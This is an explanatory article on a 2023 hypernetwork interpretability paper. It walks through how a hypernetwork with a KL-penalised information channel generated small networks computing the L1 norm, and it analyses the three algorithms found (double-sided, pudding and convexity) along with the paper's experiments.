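# Generating interpretable networks with hypernetworks (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023)

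## What is the paper trying to do, and how does its hypernetwork write a network?

*Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) is a preprint by Isaac Liao, Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, and penalised complexity in those weights. Each target network, which received the weights, had to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. By studying drawings of the target networks, they found three algorithms for this sum, two of which they had not expected.

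### Weights, neurons and the L1 norm

The target network is a short chain of arithmetic. Between its inputs and its output sits a layer of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a number specific to that connection (a weight), adds the products to a constant (a bias), and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the total. The output neuron forms a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' values and adds a bias of its own. With 16 inputs x and 48 hidden neurons, this comes to

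output = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · f( bⱼ + Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ )

where i runs over the inputs, j over the hidden neurons, and f is the activation function. If f were a straight line, the whole expression would collapse into one weighted sum of the inputs, and no weighted sum can produce an absolute value. The bend in f does the real work.

The best-known bent curve is ReLU, which leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Liao, Liu and Tegmark used swish, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth curve that is close to ReLU when z is far from zero. Swish gives 4.97 at z = 5 and −0.03 at z = −5, where ReLU gives 5 and 0. The two differ more near zero, such as at z = −1, where swish gives −0.27 and ReLU gives 0.

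The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the L1 norm of (3, −1, 2) is 6. Liao, Liu and Tegmark drew each of the 16 inputs independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), which makes the norm about 12.8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. They then shifted and rescaled the correct answers to have mean 0 and variance 1, so a network that always answered 0 would have a root-mean-square error of 1. The task's simplicity is useful because anyone who knows how to compute an L1 norm can notice when a network does it some other way.

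Ordinary training uses gradient descent, a procedure that changes a network's weights in many small steps. Each step goes in a direction that lowers the loss, which measures the network's error on examples. The trained network may do its task very well while nobody can tell how.

### Decoding, encoding and the dilemma between them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a network runs from its weights and activations. Liao, Liu and Tegmark distinguish decoding, which turns a network's weights into an algorithm, from encoding, which turns an algorithm that a person already understands into weights. Decoding is the field's main goal, but it is hard because researchers have few clues about where in the weights to look or what to look for. The compiler Tracr does encoding for transformers, the type of network behind language models. An encoded network is readable by definition,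 since somebody wrote down its algorithm first.

Liao, Liu and Tegmark wanted a network whose algorithm nobody had specified but a person could still work out afterwards. Training can produce any algorithm that works, including one no person has thought of, but the resulting weights are unreadable. Building a network by hand gives readable weights, but it can't reveal a new algorithm because the builder has to supply it. They tried hypernetworks for two reasons. A hypernetwork tends to produce regular patterns of weights, which is close to what people mean by a readable network. It also lets a researcher control complexity and so compare a family of networks ranging from simple to elaborate.

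The paper later became chapter 3 of Liao's MIT master's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), where Liao describes the aim differently. Liao asks what it would mean for a network to be interpretable to a machine, and proposes that a machine interprets weights by fitting a generative model to them, that is, a model that can produce new sets of weights that also work well. Whatever regularities the generator has picked up about good weights are then the machine's interpretation of them. Liao hoped that such a generator would also capture the interpretations people arrive at, but on this view the generator is the main goal and human readability is a welcome by-product. The wording of the thesis suggests that the generator learns from a collection of well-trained networks, but the experiment had no such collection, and the hypernetwork learned only from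 the target network's error on the L1 task.

### Where hypernetworks come from

*HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) traces the idea of one network setting another's weights to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of 1992, in which one network produces changes to the weights of a second, and to HyperNEAT (2009), in which an evolved network computes each weight from the coordinates of its connection. Ha and colleagues' contribution was to train both networks together by gradient descent and to make the method work on practical image and language tasks. In an appendix experiment relevant to readability, a network of 801 parameters computed the 200,704 hidden-layer weights of a digit classifier from coordinates alone. The weights formed smooth, regular patterns, but accuracy was 93.5%, against 98.5% for the conventional network. Ha and colleagues therefore gave each layer a learned vector as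 input instead of coordinates. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats hypernetworks as one branch of weight generation, alongside generators that use diffusion, the technique behind many image models.

### From a weight's position to its value

Liao, Liu and Tegmark returned to using positions. Their target network has 865 parameters: 16 × 48 = 768 weights leading into the hidden layer, 48 hidden biases, 48 weights leading to the output and one output bias. Ordinary training would adjust these numbers directly. Here, the hypernetwork computes all of them afresh at the start of every training step. The target network then runs on a batch of examples, and the gradient of its loss flows back through it into the hypernetwork.

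The hypernetwork holds a list of numbers for every weight of the target network and updates all the lists together through four layers. Several kinds of operation run side by side in each layer:

- Position codes enter the list. They state which layer the weight belongs to, which input it comes from (for weights in the first layer) and which output it leads to (for weights in the last).
- Five random numbers enter the list, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.
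- A block of 20 numbers passes through an activation function, as in any network.
- Attention heads, one at each neuron of the target network, pass information between weights that share a neuron.

A linear step then moves numbers between these blocks, so the output of one operation can become the input of another in the next layer. Liao, Liu and Tegmark compare this step to shunting trains between tracks.

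In attention, each weight sends a query, a key and a value, each a vector of five numbers, to the neuron at each end of its connection. At the neuron, the attention head compares each weight's query with the keys of all the weights meeting there and returns a mixture of their values, in which the closest matches count most. The list for the weight from input 3 to hidden neuron 7 therefore picks up some information about the other weights entering hidden neuron 7 and the other weights leaving input 3. After four layers, information can have travelled across the whole target network. Each list then yields two numbers. The first is the weight itself, and the second is averaged over all the weights entering the same neuron to give that neuron's bias.

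The position codes don't distinguish one hidden neuron from another. They don't need to record the order of hidden neurons, because that order has no effect on what a network computes. Han and colleagues list such swaps among the basic symmetries of weights. But a rule that treated all 48 hidden neurons alike would give them identical incoming weights, and 48 identical hidden neurons can compute no more than one can. The random numbers help to make the neurons differ, because the same rule produces different weights from different draws.

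Liao, Liu and Tegmark designed the hypernetwork to favour repetition. It applies every operation in the same form to every weight, much as an image network applies one convolutional filter at every place in a picture. If a good target network consists of one small circuit copied 16 times, once for each input, the shared rule has to express the circuit only once, and position codes and random numbers can determine where the copies go. The same rule would have to express 16 unrelated circuits separately, so the repeated version should be easier to learn. This reuse takes a lot of computing time, which the researchers describe as huge for the number of learned parameters.

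### A channel with a price

The paper acknowledges a defect in generators restricted to shared rules. Some good settings of the weights follow no evident pattern, and a rule that works from positions may never produce them, though gradient descent on the weights finds them easily. This can hurt performance, as in the digit classifier of Ha and colleagues, which did five percentage points worse with its regular weights.

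The remedy was to let in information specific to each weight but penalize it. The hypernetwork runs in two copies, an encoder side and a decoder side, which both carry out the operations above. The encoder side also gets five learned numbers for each weight, which training can set as freely as the weights of an ordinary network. The decoder side gets zeros instead. The final weights come only from the decoder side, so any information specific to a single weight has to pass to it from the encoder side.

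It crosses as samples from normal distributions. In each layer, and for each weight, both sides put out four means and four standard deviations. Call one of the encoder side's distributions q and the matching one on the decoder side p. The program draws a sample from q, hands a copy to both sides, and adds the KL divergence of q from p to a running total. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same, and it can be understood as the average amount of information needed to convey a draw from q to somebody who was expecting p. The usual unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For two normal distributions there is an exact formula, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step:

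KL(q‖p) = ln(σₚ/σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μₚ)²) / (2σₚ²) − ½

Here μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. Take p to be a standard normal, and let the encoder side send a value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first term is ln 10, or 2.303, and the second is 1.01/2, or 0.505. Subtracting a half leaves about 2.3 nats. Sending the same value more precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.01, takes about 4.6 nats. Sending a value that is less likely under p, such as 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, takes about 6.3. At 2.3 nats each, sending one number for each of the 816 weights would take roughly 1,900 nats.

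The distribution p can differ from the standard normal, because the decoder side computes it from the position codes and the samples already sent. If a rule on the decoder side already gives p a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the message in the example carries no additional information. Predictable weights therefore require no extra information, while arbitrary ones require the full amount, which is a second reason that training favors duplicated circuits over unrelated ones.

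This accounting follows the principle of minimum description length, a mathematical version of Occam's razor in which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest total description. Here the target network's weights are the data, the hypernetwork is the compressor, and the KL total is the size of the compressed file. The file does not include the compressor, so the shared rules that training builds into the hypernetwork add nothing to the total, however intricate they are. A strict description length would also count the hypernetwork's own parameters, which a rough count from the block sizes puts in the thousands, well above the 865 it produces. The KL total is better read as the amount of information needed to specify exceptions to the rules.

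### One training run for many trade-offs

Two quantities now pull against each other: the target network's loss L and the KL total. The authors combine them in a single objective to minimise,

log( L + β · KL )

where β (beta) sets the price of a nat. A higher β favours simpler networks. An invented example shows the exchange. One target network has a loss of 0.15 and uses no KL at all. Another gets its loss down to 0.05 by sending 100 nats through the channel. At β = 0.001 the second comes to 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15, and the two tie. At β = 0.0001 the elaborate network wins, with 0.06 against 0.15. At β = 0.01 it comes to 1.05 and loses by a wide margin.

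The logarithm preserves order, so it changes none of these conclusions, but it does change the size of the training steps. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so an objective in the hundreds does not produce larger steps merely because it is large. This matters because Liao, Liu and Tegmark drew a new value of β at every training step.

To make that possible, they added a third network, called a hyperhypernetwork. It takes the logarithm of β as input, has two hidden layers of 100 and 10 neurons, and outputs the weights of the hypernetwork, which in turn outputs the weights of the target network. They modeled this on the Pareto hypernetwork in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2020). A Pareto front is the set of compromises between conflicting goals where improving on one goal means giving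 up something on another. Older methods needed a separate model for each compromise. Navon and colleagues trained a single hypernetwork that takes the desired compromise as an input, and they covered the whole front in about the time previously needed for one point. Similarly, after one training run, Liao, Liu and Tegmark can set β anywhere from 10⁻¹² to 1, generate a target network, and see how its design changes as the weight given to simplicity changes.

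### Why the results might be readable

Liao, Liu and Tegmark give several reasons to expect people to be able to understand these networks. One is an analogy with generative models of text and images, whose output people understand easily. The analogy is weak because those models learned from sentences and pictures that people had made or chosen, whereas this hypernetwork was not trained on any readable weights.

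Their main reason is that if a network has a short description, a person trying to take it apart has fewer separate facts to find, so the simplest weights that solve the task should also be the easiest to explain. Liao has since applied the principle in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025), which minimised description length to solve 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning problems, using a 76,000-parameter model with no pretraining. That is good evidence that short descriptions help a model generalise. They may also help a human reader, but that is a separate hypothesis, and the KL total can't test it, if only because random numbers add nothing to the total. A target network full of random weights may therefore count as very simple, even though a person looking at it sees 768 unrelated numbers.

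## Which algorithms did the generated networks use?

Liao and colleagues identified the algorithms by eye. They had a program draw each generated network as a diagram, looked for symmetries, and worked out which formula would produce the pattern. Most networks used one of three algorithms. The double-sided algorithm gives every input two hidden neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The pudding algorithm gives every input one hidden neuron and corrects the result with the plain sum of the inputs. The convexity algorithm adds up randomly oriented neurons and only approximates the right answer.

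### Drawing a network so that its symmetries show

A table of 768 weights is hard to read, partly because the hidden neurons are listed in an arbitrary order that can hide any pattern. In a force-directed drawing, each neuron's position depends on its connections, so the order doesn't matter.

Such a drawing treats the network as a physical system and lets it settle. Kobourov (2012), in *Spring Embedders and Force Directed Graph Drawing Algorithms*, describes a well-known version from 1984, in which Eades pictured the nodes as steel rings and the connections as springs, and aimed for edges of equal length and as much symmetry as possible. Liao and colleagues used gradient descent to move the neurons into positions of low energy, where the energy has three parts:

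- Every pair of neurons at distance r adds 1/r, which pushes neurons apart.
- Every connection of length r adds k·r², where k is the absolute value of its weight. This pulls connected neurons together, and strong weights pull harder.
- Every neuron at distance r from the centre of the drawing adds r², which holds the whole diagram together.

If two connected neurons were alone and nothing pulled them to the centre, they would settle at a distance r where r³ = 1/(2k) and k is the size of the weight between them. A weight of 0.5 would put them 1 unit apart, and a weight of 4 half a unit apart. A hidden neuron connected mainly to one input therefore ends up close to that input. Neurons with matching weights are subject to matching forces, so a circuit that occurs 16 times tends to appear as 16 similar groups around the central output neuron. The sign of a weight affects only its colour, red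 for positive and blue for negative, and biases don't affect the layout.

With all such methods, the system can settle in a bad arrangement. Two groups of neurons may start out tangled, and repulsion stops them from sliding past each other in a plane. In *Force-Directed Graph Drawing Using Social Gravity and Scaling*, Bannister, Goodrich and colleagues (2012) found that a strong pull towards the centre can make this worse by freezing a drawing while many of its lines are still crossed. They avoided this by starting with no pull and increasing it in steps.

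Liao and colleagues instead gave each neuron a position in four dimensions. The two extra dimensions let tangled groups move around each other, just as two beads that can't pass each other on a wire can switch places on a table. During the descent, the program shrinks the two extra coordinates more and more strongly until the drawing is flat. GRIP, an earlier system in Kobourov's survey, similarly arranges a graph in a high-dimensional space and then projects it down. Kobourov writes that basic force-directed methods do poorly beyond a few hundred nodes. The method therefore suits the target network, which has 65 neurons, but would need changes to work on a large network.

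### The double-sided algorithm

The double-sided algorithm is the one most people would write down. ReLU(x) keeps the positive part of a number and ReLU(−x) keeps the size of the negative part, so together they give the absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

To get the L1 norm, the network computes the absolute value of each input and adds the results. Each input needs two hidden neurons, one with a positive incoming weight and one with a negative one. For x = (3, −2), the input 3 contributes 3 + 0 and the input −2 contributes 0 + 2, which gives an L1 norm of 5. With 16 inputs, the network needs 32 of the 48 available hidden neurons.

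With swish, the target networks lose some accuracy near zero. A pair of swish neurons with weights 1 and −1 returns x·tanh(x/2), so the example gives 2.72 + 1.52 = 4.24. Larger weights reduce the error. With incoming weights of 3 and −3, and an output neuron that divides by 3, the curve bends more sharply and the total is 4.99.

Liao and colleagues expected only this algorithm before they ran the experiments. They report that it was the most accurate of the three and the hardest for the hypernetwork to learn.

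### The pudding algorithm

The pudding algorithm was the most common in the experiments. It rests on this formula:

‖x‖₁ = 2·Σᵢ ReLU(−xᵢ) + Σᵢ xᵢ

where ‖x‖₁ is the L1 norm. For (3, −2) the two ReLU terms are 0 and 2. Doubling their sum gives 4, the plain sum of the inputs is 3 − 2 = 1, and the total is 5. A mirror version, 2·Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ) − Σᵢ xᵢ, gives 6 − 1 = 5. The generated networks included both versions, which the paper calls positive and negative pudding.

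Comparing slopes shows why |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). The graph of |x| has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its slope increases by 2 at zero. The slope of 2·ReLU(−x) also increases by 2 at zero, but from −2 to 0, and adding x raises both slopes by 1 to give −1 and 1. One neuron per input is enough to produce the change in slope. The remaining x terms are linear and add up to a single quantity, x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆, so the network can correct all 16 inputs at once.

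Since ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x), replacing ReLU(x) in the double-sided formula gives |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). The same identity is a key step in the proofs of *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (2025), a theoretical paper on networks with one hidden layer. *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (Dereich and Kassing, 2021) shows more generally that reversing the direction of any ReLU neuron changes the network's output only by a straight-line term.

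A network still has to pass the plain sum, s, through a hidden layer of nonlinear neurons. It can do this by adding a large bias c, so that a hidden neuron computes ReLU(c + s), and subtracting c at the output neuron. With c = 10 and s = 1, ReLU(11) − 10 = 1. This fails only if s falls below −c. The sum of 16 standard normal inputs has a standard deviation of 4, so with c = 20 it would fail for about one vector in 3.5 million.

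The pudding algorithm can therefore run on n + 1 hidden neurons, or 17 for 16 inputs, as long as the inputs stay within some bound. An exact ReLU network for inputs of any size needs one more. Dereich and Kassing prove that if the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network changes slope along n different lines or planes, the smallest network that produces it has n, n + 1 or n + 2 hidden neurons, and they give conditions for each case. The L1 norm of n inputs changes slope in n places, where each input crosses zero. Whichever side of zero each of the n neurons is active on, a slope of 1 or −1 remains to be corrected for every input. With at least two inputs, two extra neurons are needed under their conditions, such as the pair ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s. The minimum for 16 inputs is 18, while the double-sided algorithm uses 32. For two inputs, the minimum is 4, the same number the double-sided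 algorithm uses.

All of this still holds with swish, because swish(z) − swish(−z) is also exactly z. A pudding network that implemented the algorithm exactly would return the same x·tanh(x/2) for each input as a double-sided network with equally large weights. If the double-sided networks were more accurate in practice, the reason must be how the generated networks implemented the pudding algorithm.

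### The imperfect version in the generated networks

Liao and colleagues write that the networks almost always implemented the pudding algorithm imperfectly, and they give an approximate formula for what the networks did instead, their equation 3. In its positive version it reads:

2·Σⱼ ReLU(−xⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢ) + Σⱼ (ReLU(c + Σᵢ xᵢ) − c)

The left-hand sum runs over 16 hidden neurons, each assigned to one input, and the right-hand sum runs over the remaining 32. The value of c grows without limit.

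Taken literally, the formula doesn't compute the L1 norm. In the left-hand sum, −xⱼ cancels the xⱼ inside Σᵢ xᵢ, so each assigned neuron would receive every input except its own. In the right-hand sum, each of the 32 leftover neurons adds the sum of all the inputs, which should be counted only once. For the 16 inputs (3, −2, 0, …, 0), the L1 norm is 5, but the formula gives 34 + 32 = 66.

The formula makes more sense as a pattern of connections with the coefficients left out. Each assigned neuron has a strong negative weight from its own input and weak positive weights from the others. The leftover neurons have equal positive weights from all inputs and large biases, and together they supply most of the plain sum. The hypernetwork could also specify this pattern with little information, because its shared rule could give the same sign to all but 16 of the 768 weights.

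The leak does no harm when positive and negative inputs balance, but it makes the answer too low when most of them have the same sign. In an invented example with two inputs, suppose each assigned neuron receives −xⱼ plus 5% of the plain sum. On average the leak supplies a tenth of the correction, so the leftover neurons should supply the other nine tenths. The inputs (3, −2), (3, 2) and (−3, −2) all have a norm of 5. For (3, −2), the assigned neurons give 2·(0 + 2.05) = 4.1 and the leftover neurons add 0.9, for a correct total of 5. For (3, 2), the assigned neurons output 0 and the leftover neurons give 0.9·5 = 4.5. The total for (−3, −2) is also 4.5.

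### The convexity algorithm

The convexity algorithm has no neuron for any particular input. Its formula is

‖x‖₁ ≈ α·Σⱼ swish( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ )

where j runs over all 48 hidden neurons, α is a constant, and each weight Wᵢⱼ is a random draw from some distribution D. According to Liao and colleagues, D is usually symmetric and has sometimes one peak and sometimes two. They describe the algorithm as imperfect but easy for the hypernetwork to produce. That fits the design, since the hypernetwork gets random numbers for free and doesn't have to settle which neuron serves which input.

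The convexity algorithm is named for the shape of the L1 norm. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. With two inputs, the graph of the L1 norm is an upside-down pyramid with four flat faces, which is convex. The graph of a ReLU neuron is also convex. It looks like a sheet of paper with one fold, and adding many of these graphs, folded in random directions, produces a bowl shape. Swish is convex only between about −2.4 and 2.4, but this range includes its bend.

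This bowl has a different shape from the L1 norm's, however. The paper doesn't calculate how closely the network can imitate the L1 norm, but a simple case gives an estimate. Suppose there are very many ReLU neurons and D is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. For a fixed input x, the neurons' total inputs are then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation τ·‖x‖₂, where ‖x‖₂ = √(Σᵢ xᵢ²) is the Euclidean length of x. The average ReLU output is τ·‖x‖₂/√(2π). The network's output is therefore proportional to Euclidean length, and no choice of α turns this into the L1 norm. For example, the vectors (3, −2) and (5, 0) both have an L1 norm of 5, but their lengths are 3.61 and 5. If α is set so that the answers are right on average for standard normal inputs, the network returns about 4.6 for (3, −2) and 6.4 for (5, 0).

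Swish neurons with small weights behave slightly differently, because swish(z) is close to z/2 + z²/4 near zero. The z/2 terms cancel on average, and the z² terms make the output follow the squared length Σᵢ xᵢ². For standard normal inputs, the correlation between |xᵢ| and xᵢ² is 0.94, and so is the correlation between their sums over 16 inputs. Squared length therefore leaves about 12% of the variance of the L1 norm unexplained, a typical error of 0.85 on a norm that averages 12.8. Length itself leaves about 11% unexplained. The approximation is reasonably good because random vectors with 16 entries seldom have nearly all their length in one entry.

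The distribution D in the generated networks need not be normal. For small weights this makes no difference to the average, because any independent weights with mean 0 and the same spread give the same squared length. For larger weights the shape of D can matter, though less as the number of inputs grows. In *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs*, Tsuchida, Roosta-Khorasani and Gallagher (2017) studied the average product of a random ReLU neuron's responses to two input vectors. They proved that for a wide class of weight distributions, this average approaches its value for normal weights as the number of inputs grows, provided that a few entries don't dominate the input vectors. Sixteen inputs may be too few for the limit to be accurate.

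The small number of hidden neurons is a bigger problem. Forty-eight random directions cover a 16-dimensional space unevenly, so the bowl is lopsided. With small, normally distributed weights, the unexplained share rises from 12% to about 35%, even if the z/2 terms cancel perfectly. Training can do better by producing weights that are more regular than independent draws.

### How surprising are the two unexpected algorithms?

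The pudding algorithm rests on a one-line identity, and Dereich and Kassing had published both the general version and the exact neuron count two years before the preprint of *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*. The NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, which supported Liao and colleagues' work, therefore overstates pudding's novelty when it calls the pudding and convexity algorithms "entirely new" in an undated summary on its website. Liao and colleagues make the more modest claim that the pudding algorithm needs fewer hidden neurons than they had thought possible.

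Liao and colleagues suspect that a target network trained in the ordinary way, without a hypernetwork, also uses a messier version of the pudding algorithm, with random signs and a varying number of neurons per input. They couldn't confirm this because that network was too hard to interpret. The hypernetwork's version was orderly enough to recognise.

The convexity algorithm is less of a discovery about the L1 norm because it mostly measures another quantity that correlates with the norm on this kind of data. It would fail badly on vectors with one large entry and 15 zeros, whereas the double-sided algorithm and a clean pudding network would still work.

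Even so, three researchers who knew exactly what the task was had predicted only one of the ways a 65-neuron network would do it. They did not think of the pudding formula until they saw it in a drawing, though it was simple enough to verify in a minute.

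## When does each algorithm appear, and what else did the experiments show?

Liao and colleagues trained the hypernetwork 33 times, each with a different random seed. The convexity algorithm always appeared first. The pudding and double-sided algorithms developed later, mostly at low values of β, where the penalty on information is small. Some hypernetworks could also generate working networks of sizes not used in training.

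The researchers used standard normal inputs and rescaled answers throughout, and their program kept drawing new examples, so there was no fixed set to memorise. They saved copies of each hypernetwork during training, which ran to about 200,000 steps according to the plots in Liao's thesis. From each copy they generated target networks while varying β from 10⁻¹² to 1 in 30 steps, each about 2.5 times the last. When β is 10⁻¹², 1,000 nats of information add only a billionth to the loss, but when β is 1, a single nat adds as much as the whole error of a network that always answers 0.

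### Three numbers for telling the networks apart

One sweep over all 33 hypernetworks produces nearly a thousand target networks, too many to sort by looking at drawings, so Liao and colleagues defined three order parameters to sort them. In physics, an order parameter is a number that distinguishes phases of matter, as magnetisation does for a magnet above and below its critical temperature. All three of the paper's parameters are calculated only from W, the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons.

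The first is double-sidedness:

minᵢ min( −minⱼ Wᵢⱼ , maxⱼ Wᵢⱼ ) / medianᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|

The double-sidedness formula finds each input's strongest positive and strongest negative weights and keeps the weaker of the two. It then takes the lowest result over all inputs and divides it by the median size of all the weights. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, six hidden neurons and background weights of 0.1. If each input has one weight of +1 and one of −1, as in the double-sided algorithm, the double-sidedness is 1/0.1 = 10. If each input has a single strong weight of −1, as in the pudding algorithm, its strongest positive weight is only 0.1, so the double-sidedness is 0.1/0.1 = 1. A convexity network with normally distributed weights would typically score about 2. Because the formula uses the lowest result, a single input without a strong pair is enough to lower the whole network's score.

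The second order parameter, strongest connection, is the largest absolute value in W. With swish, larger incoming weights make a hidden neuron's bend sharper. The double-sided and pudding algorithms need sharp bends at zero, unlike the convexity algorithm, so a low value points to the convexity algorithm. The parameter would mean little with ReLU, because multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

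Seed dependence compares two weight tables, W and V, that the same trained hypernetwork generates from different random numbers:

‖W − V‖² / (‖W‖² + ‖V‖²)

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The result is 0 if the tables are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. If half of the strong weights stay in place and the other half move, the result is about 0.5. A low value suggests that the hypernetwork has memorised where the strong weights go.

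The researchers classified the networks using only double-sidedness and strongest connection. In a plot of the order parameters, the networks fall roughly into three clusters, and the researchers drew the boundaries between them by hand. A program then applies these boundaries, which is the only automatic part of the classification. The paper gives no error rate for the classification, and a network halfway between two algorithms still gets one label.

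### How the algorithms developed

After the convexity stage the runs diverged, and Liao and colleagues sort them into five patterns. Some convexity networks turned into pudding networks and others into double-sided ones. Some pudding networks later became double-sided too. Often these changes happened only at low β, while networks generated at high β kept the convexity algorithm. In one pattern, however, the pudding algorithm took over at every β. Pudding was the most common algorithm overall, but they don't report how many of the 33 runs followed each pattern.

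Where β made a difference, the convexity algorithm appeared at the highest values, followed by pudding and then double-sided, which is also their order from least to most accurate. The boundary between algorithms moved to higher β during training and then settled. This may be because β sets the penalty for each nat of information. Suppose that switching to the pudding algorithm lowers the loss by 0.3 and takes 300 extra nats. The reduction in loss then exceeds the added penalty at any β below 0.3/300, or 0.001. If the hypernetwork later learns to specify the same network with 150 extra nats, the limit rises to 0.002. The limit stops rising when training no longer reduces the number of extra nats.

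Liu and Tegmark had already seen networks learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of these networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. Some used a known "clock" algorithm, which adds the two angles, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Others used a "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values. When the researchers gradually replaced the attention mechanism with a constant, the networks switched sharply from clock to pizza, and wider networks switched sooner.

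Zhong and colleagues also classified their networks with two numbers, but computed them from the networks' outputs and gradients, not from raw weights. Their clock and pizza networks both reached perfect accuracy, whereas in the L1 experiments the choice of algorithm is partly a choice between accuracy and simplicity.

The number of algorithms also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Similarly, the double-sided and pudding algorithms both add up 16 absolute values and differ only in how they compute each one. The convexity algorithm differs from both even at this level.

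### Memorised and random assignments

A pudding network needs an assignment of hidden neurons to inputs. Liao and colleagues believe their hypernetworks found such assignments in two different ways.

The researchers think that in most of the patterns, the hypernetwork memorised an assignment, which the encoder side stored in its learned parameters and sent through the KL-penalised channel whenever the hypernetwork generated a network. But in the pattern where the pudding algorithm took over at every β, the KL total was almost zero throughout. They concluded that these hypernetworks generated a new assignment each time from random numbers that carried no KL penalty. Greater accuracy then required no extra information through the penalised channel, so β made no difference.

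There are 48 × 47 × … × 33, or about 5 × 10²⁵, ways to give each of the 16 inputs a hidden neuron of its own. The position codes don't distinguish the hidden neurons, so the decoder side can't favour any of these assignments over the others. Memorising one therefore takes at least ln(5 × 10²⁵), or about 59 nats. A network that always answers 0 has a loss of 1, so an assignment can reduce the loss by at most 1, and memorising it can be worthwhile only if β is below 1/59, or about 0.017. The real limit must be lower, because a convexity network already does better than answering 0. This explains why memorised assignments appear only at low β, while random ones can appear at any β.

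To test their explanation, Liao and colleagues removed the encoder side by sampling from the decoder side's distribution p wherever the hypernetwork normally samples from the encoder side's distribution q. This blocks a memorised assignment but keeps the random numbers. Only the hypernetworks with almost no KL still wrote working pudding networks.

The low-KL hypernetworks were almost guaranteed to succeed in the ablation, because a KL total near zero means that q and p are nearly the same. The failure of the others is more informative, because it shows that their target networks needed the information in the channel. A high KL total alone would not prove this, since at β = 10⁻¹² a hypernetwork could send thousands of useless nats with almost no penalty. The ablation doesn't show that the information was an assignment, because removing the encoder side also removes everything else the channel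 carries.

Changing only the random numbers gives better evidence on that point. In their general description of the pudding algorithm, Liao and colleagues report that this didn't change which hidden neurons served which inputs, and they call the assignment hard-coded. That fits a memorised assignment, but it can't be true of the hypernetworks that create a new assignment each time, so the general description is too broad.

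The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the channel's direction. According to the main text, the decoder side stores the assignment and passes it to the encoder side for output. According to the appendix, information goes from the encoder side to the decoder side, which outputs the weights. Only the appendix's version fits the ablation, because an assignment stored on the decoder side would survive if the encoder side were removed. The main text has probably swapped the two terms.

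### Networks of other sizes

A memorised assignment works for only one shape of network, because the encoder side has learned numbers for the 816 weights of the 16-48-1 network and none for the extra weights of a larger one. A hypernetwork that makes random assignments doesn't need learned numbers for each weight, so its shared rule can run on any number of weights.

Liao and colleagues used a hypernetwork of this sort, trained only to generate networks with 16 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, to generate networks of other sizes without retraining. Many of these performed about as well as networks of the original size. The researchers mapped the losses, with contours at 0.07 and 0.15, and the low-loss region extended towards networks with both more inputs and more hidden neurons. If these losses are root-mean-square errors, as in the thesis's plot of the ablation, a loss of 0.07 at the original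 size is an error of about 0.17 on a norm that averages 12.8.

On that reading, the hypernetwork can't be assigning inputs independently at random. If each of the 48 hidden neurons received a random input, more than half of the networks would leave out at least one of the 16 inputs. Each input accounts for a sixteenth of the variance of the L1 norm, so those networks would have an error of about 0.25 or more. The attention heads probably coordinate the assignment, since they are the part of the hypernetwork that passes information between weights.

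The researchers conclude that the hypernetwork has found a general algorithm for vectors "of any arbitrarily large size". Their results show that its rule also works for shapes other than the training one, but the map in Liao's thesis stops at about 30 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, less than twice the training size in each direction. Coordinating the hidden neurons also becomes harder as networks grow. With 160 inputs and 480 hidden neurons, assigning neurons to inputs independently at random would leave out about eight inputs on average, compared with 0.7 at the original size. Nobody has tested whether the attention heads could still prevent such omissions in networks that large.

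It is also unclear how the researchers scaled the correct answers at other input sizes. For 30 inputs, the L1 norm has a mean of about 24 and a standard deviation of 3.3, compared with 12.8 and 2.4 for 16 inputs. Either the hypernetwork adjusted its output weights and bias to match, which would be impressive, or the researchers corrected for the difference themselves.

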